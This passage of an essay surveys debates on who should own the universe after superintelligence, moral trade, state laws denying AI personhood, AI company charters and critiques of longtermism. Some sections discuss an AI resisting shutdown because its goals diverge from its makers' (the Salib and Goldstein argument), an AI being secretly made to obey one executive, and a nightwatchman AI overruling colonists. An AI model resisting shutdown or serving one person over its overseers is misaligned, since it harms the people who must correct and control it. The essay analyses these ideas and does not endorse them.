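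Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as an author, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the division of space from the main text to an epilogue because they worried that Washington policymakers would "get weirded out" by a discussion of which type of auction to use for galaxies. Kokotajlo told Semafor (*View*) that the goal of the report was careful analysis rather than persuasion. Both accounts can be true, since people who analyse a question carefully may still think about how to present the answer. The team published the epilogue for anyone to read, but an official who read only the main text, which covers how to avoid a disaster, would not see the proposal for who should own the universe afterwards.

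In Alexander's description, the United States and China make the agreement. Other countries, home to nearly four-fifths of the world's people, join later as what he jokingly calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", with access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander expects each country with AIs to give them its own values or let companies and individuals do so. He expects the AIs then to settle conflicts through bargaining too complicated for humans to follow. A community's values would be considered only if some AI bargained on its behalf.

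### Trade between people with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for moral trade on a cosmic scale, in which people with different values make deals that both sides think improve the world, without either side changing its mind. On a small scale, a man who worries mainly about poverty might give up meat if his vegetarian friend donates to a charity for the poor.

Suppose there are 100 galaxies and two communities, each with 50. The Keepers want to farm and worship, and one galaxy gives them all the land and energy they could ever use. They also believe that running copies of human minds on computers anywhere is a desecration. The Growers want as many happy lives as possible and value each additional galaxy as much as the first. They score a galaxy full of copied human minds at 10 points and a galaxy full of minds designed from scratch at 9.

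Without a deal, the Growers fill their 50 galaxies with copies and get 500 points, while the Keepers leave 49 galaxies empty and grieve over the desecration. But the Keepers can offer all 49 if the Growers agree never to copy a human mind. The Growers would then fill 99 galaxies with designed minds, at 9 points each, and get 891 points, while the Keepers would live in a universe without desecration. The Growers would gain even if they received only six galaxies, since 56 × 9 is 504.

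The deal can fall through if the numbers change.

| Keepers' galaxies at the start | Value to Growers of a galaxy of designed minds | Growers' total without a deal | Growers' total if Keepers give all but one galaxy | Do the Growers accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 500 | 891 | Yes |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 495 | No |
| 10 | 9 | 900 | 891 | No |

In the second row, the Growers value designed minds so little that nothing the Keepers own can compensate them. In the last row, the Keepers start with too few galaxies to buy the promise, since they need at least 11 of the 100. Trade therefore doesn't protect a minority with strong convictions and a small share.

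If the Keepers believed that every galaxy should stay as God made it, the two sides would have nothing to trade, because each galaxy the Growers settled would be a gain for the Growers and a loss for the Keepers.

The Growers could also cheat by accepting the 49 galaxies, secretly filling all 99 with copies and getting 990 points. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates this problem with Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl promises to use some of his resources for hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, if Andy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium may look the same as one running copies of Earl. If Earl learns two million years later that Andy has been cheating, he can stop making hedonium, but Andy will already have had two million years of it.

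Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone with no interest in copying human minds could threaten to copy a trillion of them unless the Keepers pay him. The Keepers would have been better off if he had never learned what they believe. The minds that the Growers create might outnumber everyone else, but they have no part in the negotiation.

### When people can sell their claims

If owners can sell their galaxies, people who are rich when superintelligence arrives can use their wealth on Earth to buy a large part of the universe. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the epilogue presents the resulting underclass as tolerable because its members would be rich by the standards of 2026. The essay compares the scheme to the privatisation of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply.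 Within a decade, a few people had taken control of the companies.

According to the essay, dividing up galaxies would affect how long people can live as well as how much luxury they enjoy, because how long someone can live ultimately depends on usable energy. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. People who expect such a division also have a reason to seize what they can beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays their share.

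The comparison of lifespans is less persuasive than the point about incentives. Someone with one galaxy could still live for an extremely long time, and many people would be content with that even if a neighbour lived longer. People who think each extra year is worth as much as the last will see the gap as a terrible injustice, but those who think everyone should have enough may not, unless the rich use their wealth to rule the others. A commenter on the essay expected the rich to do so, since they can pay for laws that make them richer.

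The essay's main remedy is to forbid anyone to sell, lease or borrow against a share, just as the law forbids people to sell their organs. This would stop ownership from becoming concentrated, but it would also stop the Keepers from buying the promise they care about most. The essay accepts that the rule would block some exchanges that benefit both sides, and replies that people may not sell themselves into slavery either. But giving up 49 galaxies one has no use for is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's freedom. A rule that protected a minimum share and let people trade the rest would meet most of the objection.

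The other remedy is to leave most of the universe unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and a later civic process or competition would assign each further shell of space. People could then correct mistakes from one round in the next. A reader pointed out that people could clone themselves to win more in later rounds, and the author suggested treating clones as a single claimant. That would not resolve the problem of ordinary children. If each round gave every person an equal share, communities that have large families for religious reasons would gain at the expense of those that don't.

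A commenter on the plan doubted that many people would sell their claims, because if everyone received a piece of the universe at once, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. But so many claims on the market could make each one very cheap, and a buyer with a fixed amount of money would get more galaxies. Another commenter expected people who live traditional lives to place almost no value on distant galaxies compared with the Earth. If so, they are the most likely to sell, and the people who want to fill space with new kinds of minds are the most likely to buy. An equal division would then end with one set of values governing nearly everything outside the solar system, though the sellers would still have got what they wanted if they don't mind what the buyers do.

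The essay assumes that large-scale redistribution will stay politically impossible. One reader disagreed, arguing that people now defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, and many tolerate it because they hope to be rich one day, but that neither reason would hold if AI did all the work.

### Dictators and believers

Another worry is the power that owners would have over other people. One commenter feared that a deal with China would let an autocracy rule its part of the universe forever, with as many as 10⁵² future people under one dictator. That figure is Bostrom's lower bound for the number of people in the entire future, and a share in proportion to China's population would be about a sixth of it. The commenter admitted that a dictator might do little harm with his galaxies, and knew of no plan that would reliably avoid the danger without being worse in other ways.

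It matters whether the claims belong to governments or to individuals. If a Chinese farmer owns a galaxy, the Communist Party has no right to it, but a government that controls the courts and the AIs could make her sign it over. A ban on slavery and torture would not stop that government from closing churches or outlawing other parties. A right to leave would help people who could find a ship and somewhere to go, but it would do much less for people whose rulers had raised them never to want to leave. However, China's government would have no reason to join a plan that gave it nothing.

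Another commenter doubted that it would be wise to hand "large fractions of the universe" to some ordinary people, even with bans on slavery and torture, because so much value would be lost. The commenter wrote that about a quarter of the world's people are Muslims, and that many more are "religious fundamentalists of other sorts" or hold fanatical secular beliefs.

The phrase "of other sorts" wrongly implies that all Muslims are fundamentalists. The commenter also calls Muslims' share a gift, although under equal claims they would own it on the same terms as everyone else. At least one participant in the debate would therefore deny believers a share because of what they would do with it. One comment does not show how common this attitude is, and the first person to reply disagreed.

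The reply defended mutual tolerance. Every religion makes claims about good and evil that seem to give its followers a reason to stop the others from winning, and people used to fight wars over those claims, but agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most of the alternatives. The commenter thought the realistic alternative to a liberal division of space was an all-out struggle between belief systems, whose winner might be worse than any compromise.

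The same commenter doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. A third participant questioned this because believers could ask an AI to keep them faithful, and the practice might spread through a whole community as people compete to show their devotion. The defender of tolerance expected this to happen only in a small part of the universe and suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

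Part of this defence may not reassure Ruth. She would welcome the right to be left alone, but the commenter worried little about faiths like hers partly because they would probably change beyond recognition. The proposed rule could also affect practices she values, such as marriage vows and infant baptism. A community that wants its great-grandchildren to share its faith would have to persuade an official or an AI that its members had considered the alternatives.

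### Would anyone honour the claims?

All these schemes assume that ownership will still be respected after superintelligence. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies*, from January 2026, criticises the idea that people will soon exchange shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies. He thinks that people who worry about how to distribute galaxies fairly have failed to imagine how much might change. Property depends on courts, police and a general willingness to respect it. A machine that can overpower courts, police and everyone else would have no more need to respect a claim to a galaxy than European settlers had to respect the land rights of the people they displaced.

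In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a defender of the view that property rights will survive considers a plot in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has the company's AI secretly reprogrammed to obey him. The defender thinks this is very unlikely because Altman would be risking prison for power when he could simply become a trillionaire. The reply is that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key posts, and that Altman would not need to hide the plan from colleagues who were willing to go along with it.

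Neither argument settles the matter, because a company's AI could break the law against its leader's wishes or on its leader's orders, and each argument addresses only one of these dangers. Property rights could also survive both dangers and still fail far from Earth. The AI Futures Project proposes putting a "nightwatchman" on every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star, an idea that Forethought quotes and develops. The nightwatchman would be a superintelligent AI strong enough to overrule the colonists and stop them from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's version would also stop them from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The AI has to travel with the colonists because police in the next galaxy might not learn of a crime until millions of years after it happened.

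Forethought wants the nightwatchman to leave colonists free to govern themselves in every other way, but concedes that the surveillance would make the future worse for people with some conceptions of freedom or privacy. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for "impartial moral purposes", which could mean taxing the Keepers to pay for hedonium. A mistake in its rules could last indefinitely, and a fault in all its copies could endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

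Governments have already begun to make their own claims. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over other planets, but in November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that Americans have the right to settle the solar system under American law, according to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026). A farmer in Chad with a certificate for a galaxy would need the countries that can launch spacecraft to recognise it.

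Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. Even someone who values every galaxy would lose little by waiting. Galaxies drift out of reach as the universe expands, but Ord estimates that only about one part in five billion is lost each year, so a thousand years of discussion would put about 0.00002 per cent of the total out of reach. A delay would also give Ruth's church, and the four-fifths of humanity without a vote in Plan A, time to demand a say. To work, though, it would have to bind everyone who could launch a spacecraft, including those who believe that God or their country has already told them to go.

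## How the scope of concern enters laws and official policy

Governments and AI companies have already put in writing whose interests they intend to serve, though no government has offered its citizens a galaxy, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Readers of these texts have to ask separately whether a text expresses a value, whether its drafters held that value, and whether it changed a decision. For example, a town council might declare all its residents equal because the councillors believe it or because a grant application required it, and in either case the declaration might not change which streets the council repairs.

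### People who will inherit the planet

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in September 2024. It defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", and promises to safeguard their "needs and interests". It also calls for human rights "without distinction or discrimination of any kind". This wording reflects both the egalitarian and cosmopolitan commitments. It does not express strong longtermism, since it does not suggest that the number of unborn people should outweigh the claims of the living. The definition fits people on Earth much better than the digital populations in Bostrom's estimates.

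The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) would have guaranteed "the rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity". In the final version, governments promise only to ensure the "opportunity" to do so. This weakened the text, because a right gives its holder, or a guardian acting for her, something to enforce, while an opportunity is much vaguer. Negotiators also added a passage on the role of families and kept the draft's promise to protect the spiritual beliefs of Indigenous peoples.

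It is less clear how many governments believed the declaration they adopted. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) reports that negotiators contested every sentence for months, which suggests they thought the words mattered. Governments then adopted the text by consensus, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024), despite a last-minute amendment from Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others. But a government can join a consensus just to avoid being seen to oppose it.

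The declaration has had little visible effect on decisions. The draft included an option to "encourage" the UN Secretary-General to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but in the final text governments only "take note" of his proposal. Two weeks after the summit, a senior UN official promised an appointment "in the coming weeks", according to the United Nations University's *How guardian future generations can transform global policymaking*. The UN's progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the envoy's terms of reference as ready "for consideration when relevant". Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) found the post still empty in August 2026. UN officials were setting up a network of staff to promote long-term thinking across the organisation. Governments will review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

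Supporters of the declaration point to changes within countries. *One Year in Practice*, by SOIF, which campaigns for the declaration, mentions a Dutch "Generation Test" of whether policies are fair to different generations. Dutch officials had begun work on the test before the declaration existed, so it is poor evidence of the declaration's influence. A Welsh law of 2015 is a stronger example of concern for future generations shaping policy. It requires public bodies to consider future generations and created a commissioner to speak for them. The commissioner opposed a motorway near Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the environmental damage. He might have done so without the law, but the law did give future generations a representative in the decision.

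### Strategies that put the nation first

National AI strategies usually name a smaller group. In January 2025, President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", partly to promote human flourishing. His order told officials to find and reverse measures taken under his predecessor's AI order that conflicted with this aim. All three questions have fairly clear answers here, because the text states the value, Trump has expressed it many times elsewhere, and the order directed a change in policy. The order does not show that anyone involved thinks foreigners' lives are worth less, since an official, like the mayor who won't sell Chicago's parks, can put citizens first because that is her job.

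Britain's government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the minister responsible said that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe. In a 2017 plan, China set itself the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese diplomats have also called for all countries, whatever their size, to have equal rights to develop AI. That resembles the cosmopolitan commitment, but equality between countries differs from equality between people. If India and Tuvalu each have one vote, each Tuvaluan's share of a vote is more than 100,000 times as large as each Indian's.

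The European Union's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric" AI and protect fundamental rights. It bans some uses of AI altogether, which is good evidence that human-centred values can change what companies may do. The Act covers affected people "located in the Union", regardless of nationality, so it protects a visitor from Chad in Paris but generally not a French citizen in Chad. This limit is probably based on where European regulators can enforce rules, so it is weak evidence of how much European legislators care about people elsewhere.

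### Legal persons in Tennessee

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, including people and companies. Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons or to declare that they have no feelings. Four states had enacted such laws by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026): Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state had not enacted it by September.

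The enacted laws deny legal personhood, which is a narrower matter than moral worth. Cows are not legal persons, yet the law punishes people who torture them. It also treats shell companies as persons, though nobody thinks they can suffer. Someone who believed that a machine's suffering mattered could therefore vote for any of the four laws.

Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further. The Ohio bill would make AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, as quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning. That definition seems to cover a complete emulation of a human brain, so a court would have to treat the emulation as nonsentient whatever scientists discovered about it. In March 2026 the bill was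 still in a House committee.

Tennessee's legislators narrowed a bill on the legal status of AI before passing it. The original version defined "human being" to include the unborn from fertilisation, and "life" to exclude every kind of machine, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The enacted version says only that a "person" does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's summary. It passed by 93 votes to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other.

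We know more about the sponsors' beliefs than about those of the legislators who voted with them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that when Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. He also had a practical aim, which was to stop people from telling a court "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Oklahoma's sponsor telling reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots as reasons for their bill, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and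 tragic deaths* (2026).

Some of the earliest sponsors were hardly thinking about AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and that Utah's adds weather and plants. These bills were largely a response to campaigners who want rivers and forests to have rights. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state legislator introduced a bill against a "radical, anti-development agenda" that listed AI alongside astronomical objects. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. We therefore can't assume that all these votes were votes against substrate neutrality.

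No American court had treated AI as a person before these laws, so they have changed very little so far. Their main effect is to stop judges from doing so later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article and created the Sentience Readiness Index, accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. His main objection is that none of the bills includes an expiry date or a way to revisit the question. He would let legislators ban AI personhood for ten years and then make them vote again. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about liability, though it would not satisfy Claggett, who thinks God has settled the matter.

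*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, describes almost no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. The views of people who defend AI interests hardly feature in these statehouses, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about the AI debate. However, the lack of opposition could mean that few voters object to the bills.

### Property rights for the sake of human safety

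In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should do what Tennessee has just forbidden and let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They want AIs to have these rights because they think it would make AIs less likely to attack humans. They do not claim that AIs are conscious or matter morally.

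Under present law, an advanced AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, the company will want to switch it off and build one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can't pursue its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

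Made-up numbers show how trade could change the situation.

| | Both keep the peace | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |
| With trade | 7 each | Attacker 5, victim 0 | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5 instead of 3, and fighting back against an attacker earns 1 instead of 0. If peaceful trade is worth another 4 to each side, keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent earns 7 and attacking it earns 5. Contracts make the trade possible. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, and either side could sue if the other cheated. A single contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it, but many small deals give both sides something to lose.

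Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler ideas, threatening AIs with punishment and giving them a right not to be switched off. They argue that the threat will not deter an AI that already expects to be switched off. The right is hard to promise credibly, and it helps the AI only at humans' expense, whereas both sides gain from a trade.

In the numerical example, each side should still attack if it expects the other to, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If a surprise attack were worth 10 to the AI, trade worth 7 would not stop it. The AI also needs a reason to keep trading once it can do everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein reply that it may still hire humans for lesser tasks, as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But that reason disappears if the AI could earn more by using the land and energy that keep those people alive to run another copy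 of itself.

Salib and Goldstein add in a footnote that people who worry about AI suffering should adopt the safety argument too, because it avoids "intractable problems in metaethics and neuroscience" and is more likely to persuade politicians. If a legislature followed this advice, the resulting law would be almost no evidence of who is in the legislators' moral circle. Claggett wants a human to answer for any damage, while Salib and Goldstein want the machine to have something that a court can take away, yet both proposals already appeal to human interests.

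### What two AI companies promise

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. This wording covers people of every nation but not animals or machines. The charter does not promise that the benefits will be shared equally, so a future in which everyone gained a little but shareholders gained far more might fulfil it.

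The phrase has had some practical force, mostly through charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and American officials can stop a charity from abandoning its purpose. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The officials would have had the same duty if the charity's purpose had been to help only Californians. OpenAI's decision not to offer its services in China, home to about a sixth of the world's people, fits the phrase less well, although the company can reply that Chinese patients would still benefit from a drug discovered with its models. Outsiders can't tell from any of this how sincerely OpenAI's leaders hold the value.

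Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. A Hindu and an atheist might both welcome this, but pluralism also rules out some views, so a believer who thinks a wise adviser should lead people to the true faith would not welcome it.

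Anthropic is unusual in writing about its own product's moral status, which it calls "deeply uncertain". In 2023 it published principles favouring answers that did not imply that an AI has feelings or a lasting identity. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare, and in November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it had released. Both measures came before the 2026 constitution, so they show that people at the company took Claude's possible moral status seriously, but not that the document changed anything. They also cost little. A better test would be a case in which protecting Claude's possible interests meant giving up a profitable product.

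### Scoring countries on their readiness for sentient AI

Rost's Sentience Readiness Index rates how well prepared 30 countries and the European Union are for AI that might be able to feel. Rost scores each one out of 100 in six categories, then takes a weighted average. The highest overall score is 49, so none of them is well prepared by Rost's standard.

| | Overall | Policy (20%) | Institutions (15%) | Research (15%) | Professions (20%) | Public debate (15%) | Adaptability (15%) |
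|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 49.00 | 55 | 35 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| European Union | 46.75 | 55 | 25 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| United States | 45.25 | 35 | 45 | 75 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Mexico | 35.50 | 62 | 13 | 55 | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| China | 29.35 | 28 | 35 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 42 |
| Turkey | 14.25 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

*Scores from Rost, with each category's weight in brackets.*

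The average is 33. Britain leads partly because a 2022 law recognised animal sentience and set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animals. "Professions" refers to whether doctors, lawyers, journalists and engineers have guidance on handling claims about machine feelings, and almost none do.

The policy category consists of four equal parts, two of which Rost calls "Legal Definitional Flexibility" and "Foreclosure Status". Suppose one country's parliament listens to scientists, philosophers and clergy for two years and then rules that no machine can have moral status, while another country has never discussed the question and has vague laws. Judging by those two labels, the first would lose points for its decision and the second would not. Together the two parts are worth 10 points of the overall score, slightly more than the gap between Britain in first place and Austria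 in ninth. This design treats keeping open the possibility of moral status for machines as progress, and it counts a country that has firmly ruled this out as less ready.

Rost replies that every index of this kind contains value judgements and says his own are minimal. He also concedes that preparing for sentient AI could encourage people to see feelings where there are none. Claggett would still be right to say that the index isn't neutral. Rost has described leading a group that drafts model legislation on AI welfare, so he has a side in the argument.

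The scores are rough. Language models produced them from a rubric, and Rost's team and advisers then reviewed them. No independent experts scored the same countries blind. The Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3 in different runs. It finished nineteenth, but the higher score would have put it first. Rost does not report that any government has changed a policy because of its score.

### Adding ecosystems

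The scope of concern can also extend to the natural world. María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that developers should answer for what their systems do to ecosystems as well as to users and societies. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites reviews in which only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly dealt with non-human life, the environment or ecological systems.

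One of her examples is the self-driving electric car. Automation may cut a car's emissions on the road by about a fifth. But if travel becomes easier, people make longer journeys and send empty cars to collect them. Total emissions, including those from manufacturing and extra roads, may then be about 8 per cent higher than with ordinary electric cars. She wants developers to map such effects before they build a system, compare it with using no AI, and plan how to withdraw it if it does harm.

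Someone who cares only about people could support nearly all of this, since climate damage also hurts people. Pérez-Ortiz replies that human-centred rules detect ecological harm only once it reaches humans, which is too late. This argument is about how to detect harm and doesn't show that a wetland matters for its own sake. Her proposal is a research agenda that no government has adopted as such, although UNESCO's members included the flourishing of ecosystems among the values in their 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

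### Which values have force

The laws and policies reviewed here usually have less force when they cover a wider range of people or other beings. World leaders made promises to all future generations, but let the UN Secretary-General decide whether to appoint an envoy for them, and the post remains unfilled. Laws enforced by courts and regulators mostly protect people within a territory. Every American state law passed on the moral or legal status of machines goes against recognizing it, and the main measures in the other direction are inexpensive precautions taken by one company. The exceptions to the overall pattern concern animals and, in a few places such as Everett, rivers.

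Most official AI rules are human-centred, and the most forceful strategies put national advantage first. Cosmopolitan values do not dominate AI policy, and substrate neutrality has barely entered it. Little legislation therefore supports the criticism that people with wide moral circles are imposing their values through law.

The values of the people who shape a law or policy may still not be clear from its text. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to defend precautions with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and philanthropists who share longtermist concerns fund some of the research that officials read. A cosmopolitan adviser could therefore help write a safety rule that mentions only citizens, and a company that cares mainly about its shareholders can write about humanity. Researchers could use drafts, correspondence and interviews with officials to find out how often either happens.

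## Critical studies and testimony about who is pushed aside

Critics disagree about whom the AI debate pushes aside. Critics on the left mostly accept that people count equally wherever they live, but accuse longtermists of failing to act on this principle. Religious, conservative and national-minded critics reject one or more of the three commitments, or object to how technologists apply them. If a foundation hired more anti-racist campaigners, it might satisfy the first group but make the second feel even less welcome.

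### Injustice seen from a distance

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that longtermists have inherited from effective altruism an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions. One of the movement's biggest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, but she regards suspicions of fraud against him as a side issue. In her view, the movement would be corrupt even if all its donors obeyed the law.

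Crary argues that longtermists assume they can assess wellbeing from a detached standpoint, which lets them compare the wellbeing of a child in Malawi, a hen and a person in the year 3000. But she says that people who protest against racism or the dispossession of Indigenous peoples are responding to wrongs that nobody can understand without knowing their history and how institutions keep them going. She concludes that a detached observer cannot see these wrongs and will prefer remedies that leave the institutions alone.

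Suppose a mining company drove a village off its land in 1950, and the villagers' grandchildren are now in poor health. Someone calculating how to improve their welfare might recommend a clinic and could easily overlook that the company owes them the land.

Crary's argument depends on the claim that people who adopt the detached method cannot see systematic injustice. She considers a reply by Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, who say that effective altruists could also evaluate social movements and use evidence from sociology and political theory. She answers that the method itself "disqualifies" anyone who adopts it from recognising such injustice. This is too strong, because John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian and explained in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) how law, custom and upbringing kept women dependent on men. Crary could reply that Mill learned this from history and not from adding up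 welfare, but his example would still show that one person can do both.

Her criticism is more convincing as a description of what longtermists have written, and in that form it supports the framing claim. She points out that when MacAskill and Ord discuss climate change in their books, they concentrate on clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, which leave the economic system largely as it is. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she calls this empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities.

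Crary also objects that both authors treat AI and engineered pathogens as more urgent than climate change, which is already killing people, many in communities that past injustice left vulnerable. Brennan answers a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by saying that the real disagreement is about facts. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. If each catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected deaths are 820 million from AI and 8.2 million from climate change, plus the deaths a hotter climate causes without ending humanity. An official who believed Ord's figures and cared only about living people would still put AI first, unless she expected climate change to kill more than 800 million of them. If she thought the risk from AI was one in 100,000, expected deaths from AI would fall to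 82,000 and she would put climate change first.

The forecast therefore explains most of this ranking. Crary also attacks the judgement that a disaster killing everyone is far worse than one that kills billions and leaves some survivors, and longtermism has more influence on that judgement. A farmer who dies in the second disaster gains nothing from the survivors' long future.

Crary says her objections to longtermism are not fundamentally about its founders being a group of white men at an elite university, so she is not relying on the representation claim. If her argument is right, a movement with perfectly representative members that kept the same method would go wrong in the same way.

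### From eugenics to AGI

In 2024, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and Torres, the critic of successionism discussed earlier, published a paper on why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can do. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, states in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, that the moral framework behind much of this effort is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

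The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmists hope for much the same post-human future in space as extropians. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and doctors tried to control who had children, sometimes by forced sterilisation. In the second, enthusiasts hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies would let individuals improve themselves or their children.

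Gebru and Torres connect the waves of eugenics through the people involved. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Max More's extropians revived the idea, and their mailing list brought together Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who later shaped thinking about AI. Some founders and early investors of today's leading AI companies came from these circles or took advice and money from them. In a simplified guide to the paper, Globaia dates the word to 1957 and the modern movement to the late 1980s, and says that many people who work on AI do not know of the connection.

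These links between people are fairly well documented, but the charge holds only if eugenic ideas also passed from one group to the next and affect what AI companies do now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers now use correlation to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody thinks this makes their findings eugenic.

Crary offers some evidence that the ideas survived as well, though it concerns two philosophers and cannot show what motivates thousands of engineers. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in the mid-1990s, and she considers the apology racist too. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich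 countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. His argument gives every life the same intrinsic worth but still ranks people by their usefulness to the future, a conclusion that many egalitarians find repellent.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. The label "TESCREAList" covers both men, so it is of very little use in predicting what either will support. Torres has replied that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists, which makes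 the label more accurate but narrower.

Brennan, though, accepts that the label can reveal assumptions that the participants no longer notice. American Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant, because both think citizens should choose their leaders and may criticise them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise agree that human minds are not special or unique, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. This concession supports the framing claim better than the eugenic ancestry does, because it concerns what people in the debate assume now.

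Gebru and Torres advise engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. This advice does not depend on the history Gebru and Torres recount, so a transhumanist could agree with it.

### Who decides what to sacrifice

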